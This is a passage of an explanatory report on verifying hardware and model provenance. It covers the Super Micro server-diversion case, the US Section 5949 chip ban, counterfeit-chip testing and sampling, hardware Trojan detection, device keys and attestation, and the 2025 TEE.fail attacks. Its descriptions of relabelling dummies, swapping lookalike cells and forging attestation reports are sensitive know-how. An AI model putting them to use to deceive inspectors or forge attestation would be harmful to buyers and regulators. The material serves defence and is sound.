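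Prosecutors allege that the real servers had gone to China, so the conspirators filled the customer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to show the auditors. Photographs in the Justice Department's statement show some of the replicas in a rented warehouse in connection with an audit by Super Micro in August 2025.

Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared for a US Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, and then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department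 officer during the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but that date is worth confirming with the court.

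If the allegations are true, the customer received genuine servers, and the deception was about where they went next. Checking the stickers against a list of serial numbers would have shown an inspector where the stickers were, but not where the servers were. Since the dummies did not work, switching on a few servers would have revealed the fraud. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, an inspector who switched on seven chosen at random would miss the fraud less than 1% of the time. The inspector must personally choose which servers to test, because a host who controls access could put the few real machines nearest the door.

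Better record-keeping technology alone would not have solved this problem. CALCE (2026), an engineering research centre at the University of Maryland, lists blockchains and unique optical markings among the traceability methods under discussion in 2022 and 2023. A blockchain is a shared ledger designed so that nobody can change old entries unnoticed. It can protect a serial number after someone has entered it, but it cannot detect that someone has moved the sticker with that number to a different box. Markings that are hard to copy or move, or secret keys built into the device, would help more.

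### Genuine chips that US agencies may not buy

US government buyers may soon be barred from buying some parts, even those with a perfect chain of custody. From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain certain companies' semiconductors. Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* lists these companies as the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, along with their affiliates. The government can add other companies.

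The ban depends on who made the chip, not whether it is genuine. SMIC is a foundry, so a chip it makes can be authentic and unmodified, carry another company's logo, come from an authorised distributor and still fall under the ban.

For systems the government considers critical, the ban also covers products that use other products containing such chips. The FAR Council (2026), which writes the general federal purchasing rules, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. If the drone contains a banned chip, the ban could cover the ground station, even though tracing every part in the station would reveal no banned chips.

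The Council proposed a rule to implement the ban in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have issued a final version. The details may therefore change, but the statute sets the starting date.

Under the proposal, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" before it offers electronic products or services to the government. It must identify which of its products contain semiconductors and look for information on who made those semiconductors. It may use the Commerce Department's website, manufacturers' and suppliers' websites, or commercial tools that map supply chains. If these sources don't provide that information, it must ask its suppliers. It then either certifies that it made the inquiry and is not offering anything the ban covers, or discloses what it found so that the government can consider an exception or waiver.

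The Council's cost estimates suggest that it expects a fairly light inquiry. It puts the first-year cost at $51.3 million for 45,900 prime contractors and $87.2 million for 229,500 subcontractors and suppliers, or about $1,118 per prime contractor and $380 per subcontractor or supplier. That is enough to search websites and send emails, but not to open many chips to see who made them.

The Council considered requiring a hardware bill of materials, which lists a product's components, as evidence. It decided against this for now because of the cost and because too few electronics companies use such lists. Companies will therefore often certify what their suppliers have told them, and certificates of conformance have the same weakness. The Commerce Department may also publish a list of organisations that have certified their own products as free of banned chips. Contractors could rely on that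 list unless they had reason to doubt an entry.

A contractor that finds or suspects a banned chip in a product it has supplied would have 72 hours to report it in writing, although the statute allows up to 60 days. If another company made the product, a timely report protects the contractor from civil liability. A contractor that made the product itself is protected only if it has also made a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the banned chips.

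Agencies can keep equipment they already own when the ban begins and continue buying spare parts for it. The proposal also gives commercial products with no alternative source an extra year, until 23 December 2028.

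## Inspecting and testing parts for counterfeits

The company cannot fully confirm the papers for its 600 broker FPGAs, so it has to examine the chips themselves. The usual guide is SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), which is for laboratories that look for counterfeit electronic parts. The standard applies once a buyer has decided to use parts that cannot be traced to the original manufacturer, came from a broker or independent distributor, or give some other reason for concern. It does not apply to the 400 chips that the company bought from an authorised distributor, provided their records lead back to the manufacturer.

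SAE treats testing as a fallback for buyers who cannot use an authorised source or redesign the system, and warns that "no amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic". A failed test can be good evidence that a part is counterfeit, but a pass means only that the laboratory did not find the defects it looked for.

According to an April presentation, *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026), the 2018 revision is still current and a full update is in progress. The update will add test methods and cover some kinds of tampering, so a buyer should name the edition in the order to the laboratory.

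### How risk sets the depth of testing

Azarian (2022), chair of the committee that maintains the standard, describes its scheme for deciding how much testing a part needs in *SAE AS6171*. The buyer rates how likely the supplier is to provide a counterfeit, how the component's failure would affect the product, and the worst that could follow if the product failed. The buyer then adjusts the score for the part's availability and any earlier problem reports, and the result places the part in one of five tiers from very low to critical risk. An FPGA from the same broker would therefore need more testing for a flight computer than for a classroom kit.

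The standard lists 69 defects that may indicate counterfeiting, such as damaged leads, broken internal wires and the wrong materials. It rates a set of tests by the average confidence that the set will detect the defects relevant to that type of part. The target for moderate risk is 65%. This does not mean that the tests catch 65% of counterfeits, because one fake may have six of the defects and another may have none. Azarian also says the field still needs unbiased data on how well the tests work against different fakes, so buyers should not treat the percentages as measured success rates.

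A laboratory that receives no risk assessment from the buyer must run at least the moderate-risk tests, according to a checklist from PJLA, a body that accredits laboratories. For complex chips, these are:

- a general visual inspection of the whole lot, and a detailed one of a sample
- checks for remarking and resurfacing, and of the part's dimensions
- X-ray fluorescence of the leads and other materials
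- two-dimensional X-ray imaging
- an internal inspection after opening the package
- a basic electrical test at room temperature.

The last item does not suit the FPGA buyer, who needs chips of a particular temperature grade. A commercial chip re-marked as industrial may work perfectly at room temperature. The buyer can ask for more testing, since SAE International's *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* calls for the buyer and the laboratory to agree on the level of electrical testing.

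### Inspecting the outside

Inspectors begin with a magnifying lamp or a low-power microscope, generally at less than 10 times magnification. Guin and colleagues describe the usual signs of a recycled chip: bent leads, leftover solder, scratches, and faint traces of an old marking under the new one. On one Intel chip, the mark left by a heat sink showed that it had been used. Comparing a suspect chip with a genuine one also helps. Das shows a fake Motorola microcontroller that lacked the country of origin printed on the real one.

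Visual inspection doesn't damage chips and is cheap enough to use on every one in the lot. But it reveals nothing about the inside, and a careful counterfeiter can clean the leads and match the printing.

Solvent tests can reveal that a chip has been re-marked. A counterfeiter typically grinds off the old text, hides the scratches under a thin new coating, and prints on top. The laboratory rubs the surface with solvents to see whether the ink smears or the coating comes off. This is how GAO's laboratory found another manufacturer's name on a part GAO had bought. The test misses chips that still have their original marking, as some recycled ones do, and coatings that resist the solvent. The chip should still work afterwards, but it may no longer look new, so it makes sense to test only a sample.

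Some counterfeiters remove a part's marking by blasting it with a fine powder, such as aluminium oxide or baking soda. According to Guin and colleagues, finding the traces of blasting typically requires magnification of 200 times or more, or instruments that identify the materials on the surface.

X-ray fluorescence identifies the metals in a chip's leads without damaging the chip. The machine fires X-rays at the leads, and each element gives off X-rays at its own set of energies. If the data sheet specifies a tin-lead finish and the machine finds pure tin, somebody may have replated the leads to hide signs of use. A recycled chip with its original leads in good condition will still pass, and so will a fake whose maker used the right plating.

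### Seeing inside a closed package

X-ray imaging shows the die (the piece of silicon inside the package) and the fine bond wires that connect it to the leads. Guin and colleagues give examples of one lot with dies of two sizes and of a package with no bond wires. They class the method as generally non-destructive.

Ideally, the laboratory compares the X-ray image with that of a part known to be genuine, called a "golden" sample. Without one, it can only compare the chips in a lot with each other, which won't reveal a counterfeit if they are all the same fake. The FPGA company can lend the laboratory a few of its 400 authorised chips to use as golden samples. Even with these, an X-ray cannot show the lettering on the die, and a recycled chip will usually look right because its inside is genuine.

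Acoustic microscopy uses ultrasound, normally with the chip under water. Sound reflects strongly from a gap, so the image shows where layers of the package have separated. The heat used to remove a chip from an old board can cause this separation, but so can storing a new chip in damp conditions, so the result is only grounds for suspicion. The method can also detect an old marking beneath a new coating. It cannot establish who made the die or whether the circuit works. A chip normally survives the test if the laboratory dries it properly afterwards. The moderate-risk set of tests omits acoustic microscopy, so a buyer worried about recycled parts may want to add it.

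### Electrical tests

Electrical tests range from quick checks to many hours of work. In a curve trace, the laboratory varies the voltage on a pin and records the current. DC tests measure steady voltages and currents, AC tests measure speed and timing, and functional tests check whether the chip performs its intended function. The laboratory can repeat these tests at the limits of the chip's temperature range.

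Cheap tests can miss serious differences. Atadiat's *An Introduction to Counterfeit ICs*, an engineering blog post, describes fake amplifier chips that missed their specified slew rate (how fast the output can change) by a factor of ten. Only a test that included AC measurements identified the fakes.

FPGAs are particularly hard to test because they do nothing until someone loads a design onto them. The University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018), a set of lecture slides, lists the standard electrical tests for memories and FPGAs. These tests check for broken or shorted pins and measure DC values at the temperature limits, but they leave the FPGA unprogrammed. To find out whether the logic works at full speed, a company would have to pay engineers to load and run test designs.

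Recycled chips are difficult to detect with electrical tests because they often still meet the data sheet. But chips age with use, so laboratories can look for shifts in leakage current, timing or the voltage at which transistors switch. New chips also vary, so laboratories need golden samples to know what is normal. *FedEDAuth* (2026) describes a method by Surabhi and colleagues that avoids this need. They age a chip briefly in the laboratory and estimate from its pattern of errors how long it has been in service. This could help buyers of discontinued parts, who may have no golden sample, but it is a research method and not one of the standard's usual tests.

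Most electrical tests leave the chip fit for use. Burn-in, which runs the chip under stress for a long time to provoke early failures, uses up part of its life.

### Opening the package

The laboratory can remove the chip's package, usually with acid, and examine the die under a microscope. Manufacturers often put a name, a part code and a year on the silicon, where a counterfeiter cannot easily change them. Opening the package is the surest way to find a die that does not match the label. Atadiat reports that SparkFun, an electronics distributor, found that a reel of chips marked as ATmega328 microcontrollers contained power-supply controller dies.

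Checking the markings on the die does not detect recycled chips, because their dies are genuine. It may also fail to detect a remarked chip if the manufacturer uses the same die for every grade and sorts the chips by testing them. The laboratory destroys each chip it opens, so the result applies directly only to chips the company can no longer use.

### What companies reported to ERAI in 2025

Of the 748 parts that Akhoundov counts for 2025, 60.02% were obsolete and 36.15% were active, meaning the manufacturer still sold them, though sometimes with a long wait. Buyers therefore need to test active parts from the open market too.

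Of the suspect counterfeits, 24% had passed electrical testing, 12% had failed it, and the remaining 64% evidently came without an electrical result. These numbers cannot give a detection rate for electrical tests. Two-thirds of the parts with a result had passed, but the list includes only parts that somebody caught, so it omits fakes that passed all their tests. It also omits "nonconforming" parts that had failed only an electrical test, and passes that reporters left out. These omissions bias the result in different directions, by unknown amounts.

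The rate of counterfeits in the market cannot be calculated from these figures either, because ERAI does not know how many parts its reporters handled. Reports fell by 29.1% from 2024 while global chip sales rose by 25.57%, but this is weak evidence that counterfeiting is in decline. Without a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in May 2024, the fall is only 7.4%. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 80% of the 2025 reports, and original manufacturers 4%. If a few large distributors stopped reporting, the total would drop even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

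Guin and colleagues cite an estimate that counterfeits make up around 1% of semiconductor sales. That figure is more than ten years old, and a market-wide average is weak evidence of how common counterfeits are in one broker's stock.

### How many chips to sample

Suppose the company had bought all 1,000 chips from the broker and sent some of them for destructive tests. Let f be the share of fakes in the lot and n the number of chips tested. A chip picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − f, so all n are genuine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one fake is therefore

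P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Testing 50 chips gives a 92.3% chance of finding at least one fake if 5% of the lot is fake, but only a 39.5% chance if 1% is. To have a 95% chance when 1% is fake, the company would have to test 299 chips. The five chips it sent to the laboratory in the earlier custody log would have had only a 23% chance of including a fake even if 5% of the lot were fake. The 5% and 1% figures are illustrative, since the buyer does not know the true share, f.

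The formula assumes that the lot is much larger than the sample. Because the laboratory does not put tested chips back, the exact number of chips to test from a lot of 1,000 with ten fakes is a little lower, at 258. At the invented price of $150 per chip used earlier, testing them would still destroy $38,700 of stock. The University of Florida slides give a test time of several hours per part, so at three hours each the work would take 774 hours. Laboratories therefore inspect the whole lot by eye and open only a few chips.

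The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every fake it examines. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance of finding one among 50 samples from the 1% lot falls from 39.5% to 36.4%. Poor sampling can reduce the chance by more than this, because a dishonest seller might put genuine chips at the top of each tray or the start of each reel. The inspector should therefore choose positions at random from every container.

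If all 50 samples are clean, the company can say with 95% confidence only that less than about 5.8% of the lot is fake. A lot of 1,000 chips could still contain more than 50 fakes.

### Combining the source with the test

Now suppose the company uses non-destructive tests on all 1,000 chips, and the tests flag 90% of the fakes and 2% of the genuine chips. The table compares a source with 20% fakes to one with 1%. These inputs are illustrative too.

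| | 20% of the source's chips are fake | 1% of the source's chips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chips in the lot | 200 | 10 |
| Fake chips that pass | 20 | 1 |
| Genuine chips that pass | 784 | about 970 |
| Chance that a passing chip is fake | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Genuine chips wrongly flagged | 16 | about 20 |

A chip that passes the same test is about 24 times as likely to be fake if it comes from the worse source. For only 0.1% of that source's passing chips to be fake, the test would have to catch about 99.6% of fakes instead of 90%. Finding a better supplier is usually easier than finding a test that good.

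A failed test is also stronger evidence that a chip is fake when the chip comes from the worse source. Of the 196 chips flagged from that source, 180 are fake. Only 9 of the about 29 flagged from the better source are, so most of those are genuine, and the company should run a second, different test before accusing the seller.

A risk of 0.1% per chip can still be too high for a company that installs every chip in a lot. If ten fakes each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. But fakes in one lot often come from the same workshop and share defects, so a test may well catch all of them or none. The chance that any get through would then be nearer 10%. That is still well above 2.2%, the level at which the broker stopped being worthwhile for critical equipment in the earlier comparison with an aftermarket manufacturer.

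### Overproduced chips and good clones

The 90% in this example is an average, and the figure varies widely between kinds of counterfeit. One criticism in the University of Florida slides is that the standards' tests cover only two kinds, recycled and remarked parts.

Overproduced chips come off the genuine production line, so tests would flag them about as often as they flag genuine chips, which is 2% of the time in the example. If all the fakes from the worse source were overproduced chips, they would make up 20% of the lot before testing and 20% of the passing chips afterwards. Some overproduced chips may fail because the factory never checked them, but a laboratory could not distinguish these from ordinary defective chips.

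Clones vary more, and a cheap one may have a different die, which the laboratory will see when it opens the package. Someone who has stolen the design files and can pay a capable factory could make a much closer copy. To detect that copy, the laboratory would need to compare its circuit in detail with that of a golden sample, which costs far more than reading the lettering on the die.

### Hardware Trojans

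Tampering with a chip's circuit produces a hardware Trojan. Azarian points out that a Trojan is useful to an attacker only if it passes all the usual manufacturing tests, so ordinary functional testing does little to find one. AS6171's current tests may catch some tampering, but SAE did not design them for that purpose. The committee has been working on netlist assurance, in which a laboratory reconstructs the circuit's list of connections from the physical chip and analyses it for unwanted behaviour.

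Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested a simpler approach in "Red Team vs. Blue Team" (2023), which was to photograph the chip and compare it with the design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the experiment. Moos had already designed chips and had them made in four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres from oldest to newest. The team could not add Trojans to the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, creating 40 small differences between the files and the chips. The other researchers then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

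The researchers prepared the chips with chemicals and mechanical tools and took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope. They used software to compare the images with the plans, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made block that performs a logical operation, and the chips contained more than 1.5 million in total. The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also flagged about 500 unchanged cells, or roughly one in 3,000. The researchers hoped that cleaner samples and better microscopes would reveal the remaining three changes.

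A later analysis of the same images suggests that better equipment would not be enough. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) compared cells by the positions of their vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. Of the original changes, 24 had replaced one standard cell with another. The new method found all 24, compared with 21 for the old method, but it raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip, compared with six for the old method.

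But those 24 replacements had not been chosen for their resemblance to the originals. When Dorschel and colleagues averaged many images of each cell type to remove noise, they found pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns, five at 28 nanometres and one each at 40 and 90. The 65-nanometre chip had only near matches. In most of the pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. The researchers swapped a handful of lookalike cells in a processor's design files, which disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered chips.

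These results apply to one kind of microscope image. Other techniques can reveal differences in how the factory treated the silicon and might distinguish some of the pairs, but using them across a whole chip would be slow and expensive. The study also considered only attackers who swap standard cells, but a dishonest factory could make other changes.

Chip designers can defend against these swaps by leaving out cell types that look identical. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28-nanometre processor without the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs, and this increased its area by only 0.013%. An attacker who swapped a cell in that design would have to use one that looks different. The company buying discontinued FPGAs cannot use this defence, because the manufacturer settled the design years ago. It probably cannot repeat the imaging test either, because it does not have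 the design files and the test would destroy any chip it photographed.

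## Checking a device's identity by its built-in keys

Laboratory tests have difficulty detecting overproduced chips and good clones, and anyone can copy a label or move it to another device. A secret key inside the device is better evidence of its identity. The device can prove that it holds the key without revealing it, so photographing the device or recording an earlier check doesn't help a counterfeiter.

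### Challenge and response

The check has five steps:

1. During production, the manufacturer installs a private key in the device or has the device generate one. It then signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a device it made.
2. The buyer's software reads the certificate and checks that it leads back to the manufacturer's root certificate. There is often an intermediate certificate between the two, so that the manufacturer can keep its most important key offline.
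3. The software sends the device a new random number, called the challenge.
4. The device signs the number with its private key.
5. The software checks the signature with the public key from the certificate.

The buyer must get the root certificate from the manufacturer, not the seller, who could supply a false one. Anyone can also copy a device's certificate, so completing step 2 alone does not show that the device is genuine. The challenge must be unpredictable, or a fake could replay a signature that someone recorded earlier. Sixteen random bytes allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ challenges, far too many to record.

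*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown et al., 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an identity check for Seagate hard drives in which the drive signs a timestamp as the challenge. This stops a simple replay of an old signature, but someone who once had the genuine drive might have collected its signatures on future timestamps. A separate check of the drive's firmware uses 16 random bytes as the challenge, which is safer.

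A correct signature shows that a device with the right key produced it, but that device may not be the one being inspected. If an inspector in the Super Micro case had sent challenges over a network that the host controlled, the host could have forwarded them to real servers in another country. An inspector can make this harder by connecting directly to the machine and cutting off its other connections.

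The check catches some kinds of counterfeit and misses others. A clone fails because it has no certified key. A remarked chip may fail if its certificate gives the true part number and grade. A recycled chip passes because it is a genuine chip with its original key. An overproduced chip fails for lack of a certificate if the design company issues the certificates and stops at the number of chips it ordered. If the foundry issues them instead, a dishonest one can certify as many chips as it likes.

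The method also requires the manufacturer to have installed keys at the factory. If the discontinued FPGAs were made without them, nobody can fix that now, because a key that a broker added later would show only that the broker once had the chip.

### Stored keys and physical unclonable functions

The simplest way to give a chip a secret is to write one into it permanently. NVIDIA does this in the H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), it burns a unique key into tiny fuses on each chip during manufacture, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read that key. The GPU signs its reports with a second key derived from identities built into the silicon. Gu and colleagues pieced together much of the design from patents, public talks and the software's behaviour, because NVIDIA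 has published few details.

A stored key stays on the chip when the power is off, so a well-equipped thief can look for it there. Whoever runs the equipment that writes the keys may also be able to copy them.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. No two chips are exactly alike, even from the same design and production line, and a PUF circuit turns their tiny differences into a string of bits. In one common design, the chip reads a block of memory just after switching on, when each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on slight mismatches between its transistors. As *QPUF 2.0* (2024) explains, two chips that receive the same challenge produce different responses.

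A manufacturer can record how each chip's PUF responds to a set of challenges before the chip leaves the factory, so that a buyer can later repeat one of the challenges and compare the responses. Alternatively, the chip can derive a private key from its PUF each time it starts and sign challenges with that key as usual, so no database of responses is needed.

Physical unclonable function (PUF) responses are slightly unreliable because temperature, voltage and age can change some of the bits. If 5% of a 256-bit response changes, about 13 bits are wrong, and even one wrong bit would produce a useless key. The chip therefore needs error correction to recover the same key every time.

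*QPUF 2.0* describes the identity of a physical unclonable function (PUF) as impossible to regenerate on other hardware. Every PUF is designed to achieve this, but whether a particular one does depends on its circuit, so a buyer should ask for test results for that design.

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* proposes spreading PUF cells across several blocks of a chip, so that their combined response identifies the whole chip. It presents this identity as a defence against recycled parts, among other threats. But a recycled chip keeps its original identity, so the buyer also needs a record showing that the manufacturer sold that chip years ago.

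### The factory's list of components

Most parts of a server have no key, so NIST's guide SP 1800-34 uses a platform certificate, a signed list of the machine's components. The manufacturer makes the certificate at the factory and ties it to the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key. Boyens and colleagues built a prototype with laptops, servers and drives from companies including Dell, HP, Intel and Seagate.

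When a machine arrives, the buyer keeps it on an isolated network and obtains its platform certificate, either from the manufacturer's website or from storage on the machine. The buyer's software checks that the manufacturer signed the certificate and that it belongs to this machine's TPM. It then compares the components it finds in the machine with those listed in the certificate. If everything matches, the buyer enters the machine in the company's inventory and puts it into service.

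Later upgrades would look like tampering unless someone recorded them. If a technician adds two memory modules, the owner can issue a delta certificate that describes the change and refers to the original certificate. The next check compares the machine with both certificates. For Dell's servers, a technician instead generates a new list and Dell signs it. Either way, anyone who can get a change approved can also make an unauthorised swap look legitimate, so the person who fits parts should not be able to approve the new record alone.

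The US National Security Agency also encourages agencies that run national security systems to test computers before accepting them, using a process that involves TPMs and platform certificates, according to SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management*.

### Swaps that the comparison detects

The comparison detects a missing component, or one whose reported details differ from the list. It is much weaker against a fake that reports the right details, because most components identify themselves only with text:

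| Component in NIST's prototype | Evidence of identity | Can a fake with copied details pass? |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Its own key | Not without the key |
| Management controller in the Dell server | Its own key | Not without the key |
| Seagate drives | Their own keys | Not without the key |
| Motherboard, memory, power supplies, batteries | Details such as maker, model and serial number | Yes |

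A memory module, for example, reports its details from a small chip on its circuit board. A counterfeiter can program that chip with the original module's serial number and fit different memory without causing a mismatch.

None of the prototype's tests used a counterfeit part with copied details. To simulate a swap on the Intel machines, Boyens and colleagues gave the software another computer's component file and, in a separate test, another certificate. Both checks failed, as they should have. They also changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, and the software detected the change. These tests show that the comparison works when the details differ. Boyens and colleagues acknowledge in the guide that their evaluation did not have testers play the attacker.

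If a worker installs a counterfeit part from the factory's stock before the factory makes the list, the certificate will include the counterfeit as an original component.

It would help if more components had built-in keys, which the guide left for future work in 2022. It pointed to the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets a computer communicate securely with its components and check them. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* now lists SPDM-based checks for several NVIDIA network cards and a switch chip. Buyers of new servers can ask which components support such checks and make that support a condition of the order.

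### Measuring firmware at start-up

A device can have the right key and still run altered firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Attestation deals with this by having the device sign a statement about what it is running.

The process begins when the device switches on. Each program computes a digest, called a measurement, of the next program before starting it. The device combines the measurements in a protected register using a hash function H:

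new register value = H(old register value, followed by the new measurement)

Suppose a device loads three programs in turn. If someone alters the second one, its measurement changes, and so does the final value of the register. The altered program cannot restore the register's expected value, because software can only add measurements to it until the next restart. No earlier program exists to measure the first one, so manufacturers normally keep it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

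To check the device, the buyer's software sends it a random number. The device signs that number together with its measurements, and the software compares the measurements with reference values from the manufacturer. Measuring a program does not stop it from running, so someone has to compare the values and act on the result.

*Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses the BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network processor, as an example. NVIDIA puts two digests in the device's certificates. One covers the hardware configuration and the first piece of firmware that can be changed, and the other covers the firmware that runs afterwards.

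Reference values are not always easy to get. For the Seagate drives, Boyens and colleagues used values that the project team had received directly. A buyer without reference values can still record the measurements when the device arrives and look for later changes, but cannot tell whether the firmware had already been altered by then.

### Attestation of a data-centre GPU

NVIDIA offers attestation for GPUs running in confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data on its way to the GPU and stops the computer's operator from reading it there. Intel (2026) lists the H100 and the newer B200 as supported by its attestation service.

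The GPU's report contains measurements relating to the driver, the software that controls the card, and to the VBIOS, the firmware that starts it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* explains the results that the checking software returns, including whether it could read the VBIOS reference values. Another result gives the status of the certificate behind the driver's reference values as good, revoked or unknown, and a buyer should not treat "unknown" as a pass. A further result shows whether the response about that certificate is fresh or a replay of an old one.

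The reference values depend on the version. A page from the IETF, an internet standards body, shows that NVIDIA publishes a separate file for each release of a driver or VBIOS. A checker with an out-of-date collection could reject a legitimate update. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current the reference values are, along with the quality of the hardware's protection and trust in its vendor.

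Attestation can fail on a card that nobody has tampered with, even when the reference values are correct. NVIDIA can repair some GPUs of the H100's generation by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. Several older drivers do not recognise the repair, so attestation fails. NVIDIA recommends driver version r550.127.05 or later. The repair happens during diagnostics run before a card is returned to the manufacturer, so a buyer who finds one on a supposedly new card has reason to ask the seller about its history.

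The GPU's report does not cover the whole computer. The GPU relies on a protected area of the main processor (CPU), and Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into that area can undermine the GPU's protection too. A thorough check therefore covers both the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the verifier checks signed reports from both an Intel processor and the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted connection only after the checks succeed. These checks do not establish whether the computer is running the right AI model.

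Some traffic between the CPU and GPU may be unsafe even when the report is valid. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's H100 protected most commands and data but left some coordinating signals exposed in shared memory. An attacker who controlled the computer could use these signals to infer what the GPU was doing and, in some cases, interfere with it. Gu and colleagues, who reported their findings to NVIDIA, tested one GPU with two driver versions, so the details may differ on newer products.

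Buyers of consumer graphics cards cannot use this system. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that the system requires data-centre hardware and trust in NVIDIA's keys, and that it does not establish where the machine is. An export inspector would need other evidence of a GPU's location.

### Compromised manufacturers and vulnerable firmware

All these checks depend on the manufacturer keeping control of its signing keys. If a thief steals a key that signs device certificates, the thief can certify any number of fakes, and every buyer's software will accept them until the manufacturer revokes the stolen key's certificate. NIST's guide lists a compromised certificate authority as a threat. A dishonest employee with access to the signing system could also certify fakes without stealing the key. A chip with a hardware Trojan added at the factory would still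 have a genuine key and a valid certificate.

Genuine devices can have firmware with security flaws. Unmitigated Risk, a personal security blog, lists a case from February 2025 in which Google found a weakness in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. An attacker could use the weakness to load malicious microcode. The affected processors were authentic, so an identity check could not have revealed the problem.

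An old firmware version with a known flaw may still match its reference value, because the manufacturer published it. The buyer should therefore use attestation to enforce a minimum version and reject anything older. This can help against known flaws, but not against those that nobody has discovered yet.

### The 2025 attacks on attestation

Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret, and in 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract it. Two teams published attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on Intel's SGX, which protects programs from the rest of the computer. In October, *TEE.fail*, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company, extended this work to newer servers, affecting current protections from both Intel and AMD.

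Researchers extracted keys from Intel machines that Intel's status check rated as fully up to date. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to *Attestable Audit* (2026). Someone with an extracted key can forge attestation reports, making an unprotected computer appear to be a genuine, protected one. The researchers also ran GPU workloads outside the protected environment while passing attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing.

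Intel's announcement on the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel did note that an optional memory-protection feature in some newer processors provides additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that removing a major cause common to the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks would require changing the processor hardware.

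The companies' position is consistent with their published limits. But customers pay for confidential computing largely to avoid having to trust whoever runs the server, and that operator can easily get physical access to it. After these attacks, a valid report is good evidence only if the customer also has reason to believe that nobody untrustworthy could have handled the machine.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that attestation reports contain no evidence that the machine is somewhere secure, and proposes adding a second signature from a TPM that a cloud provider has certified. *TEE Anchor* proposes an endorsement from the organisation that runs the machine. Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says owners can identify the platforms they control during attestation.

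These measures bring back some of the trust in the operator that attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. *Proof of Cloud* argues that large providers have little reason to attack their own data centres because they would risk their reputation. *Attestable Audit* recommends a host with nothing to gain from cheating either side. Relying on such hosts seems sensible for a customer who fears a dishonest small hosting company, but it offers less to one who fears the cloud provider itself or a government that can compel it.

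The attacks matter less to a buyer who physically has the hardware. Suppose the team that wants to run the 70-billion-parameter model buys its own servers and keeps them in a locked room. A previous owner who extracted a server's key could impersonate that server elsewhere, but the stolen key would not change what the team's own machine runs. A counterfeiter could put the key into a fake server, but would need a separate genuine machine for each different key. Reusing one key would be cheaper, but a buyer can catch that by checking all the servers in a delivery for duplicate public keys.

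## Downloading a model from its real publisher

The team that wants the 70-billion-parameter model is in a better position than the buyer of discontinued FPGAs, because the developer still gives the files away. But the team has to make sure it downloads the developer's copy. Most open models are on hubs, websites where anyone can open an account and upload files. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted more than 1.8 million models in 2025, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

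### From the announcement to the files

The team can get from the developer to the files in six steps:

1. Find the developer's own announcement of the model, on a website whose address the team already knows or can confirm elsewhere.
2. Follow the link in the announcement to the hub, and note the exact name of the account and the model.
3. Check whether the hub has verified the account.
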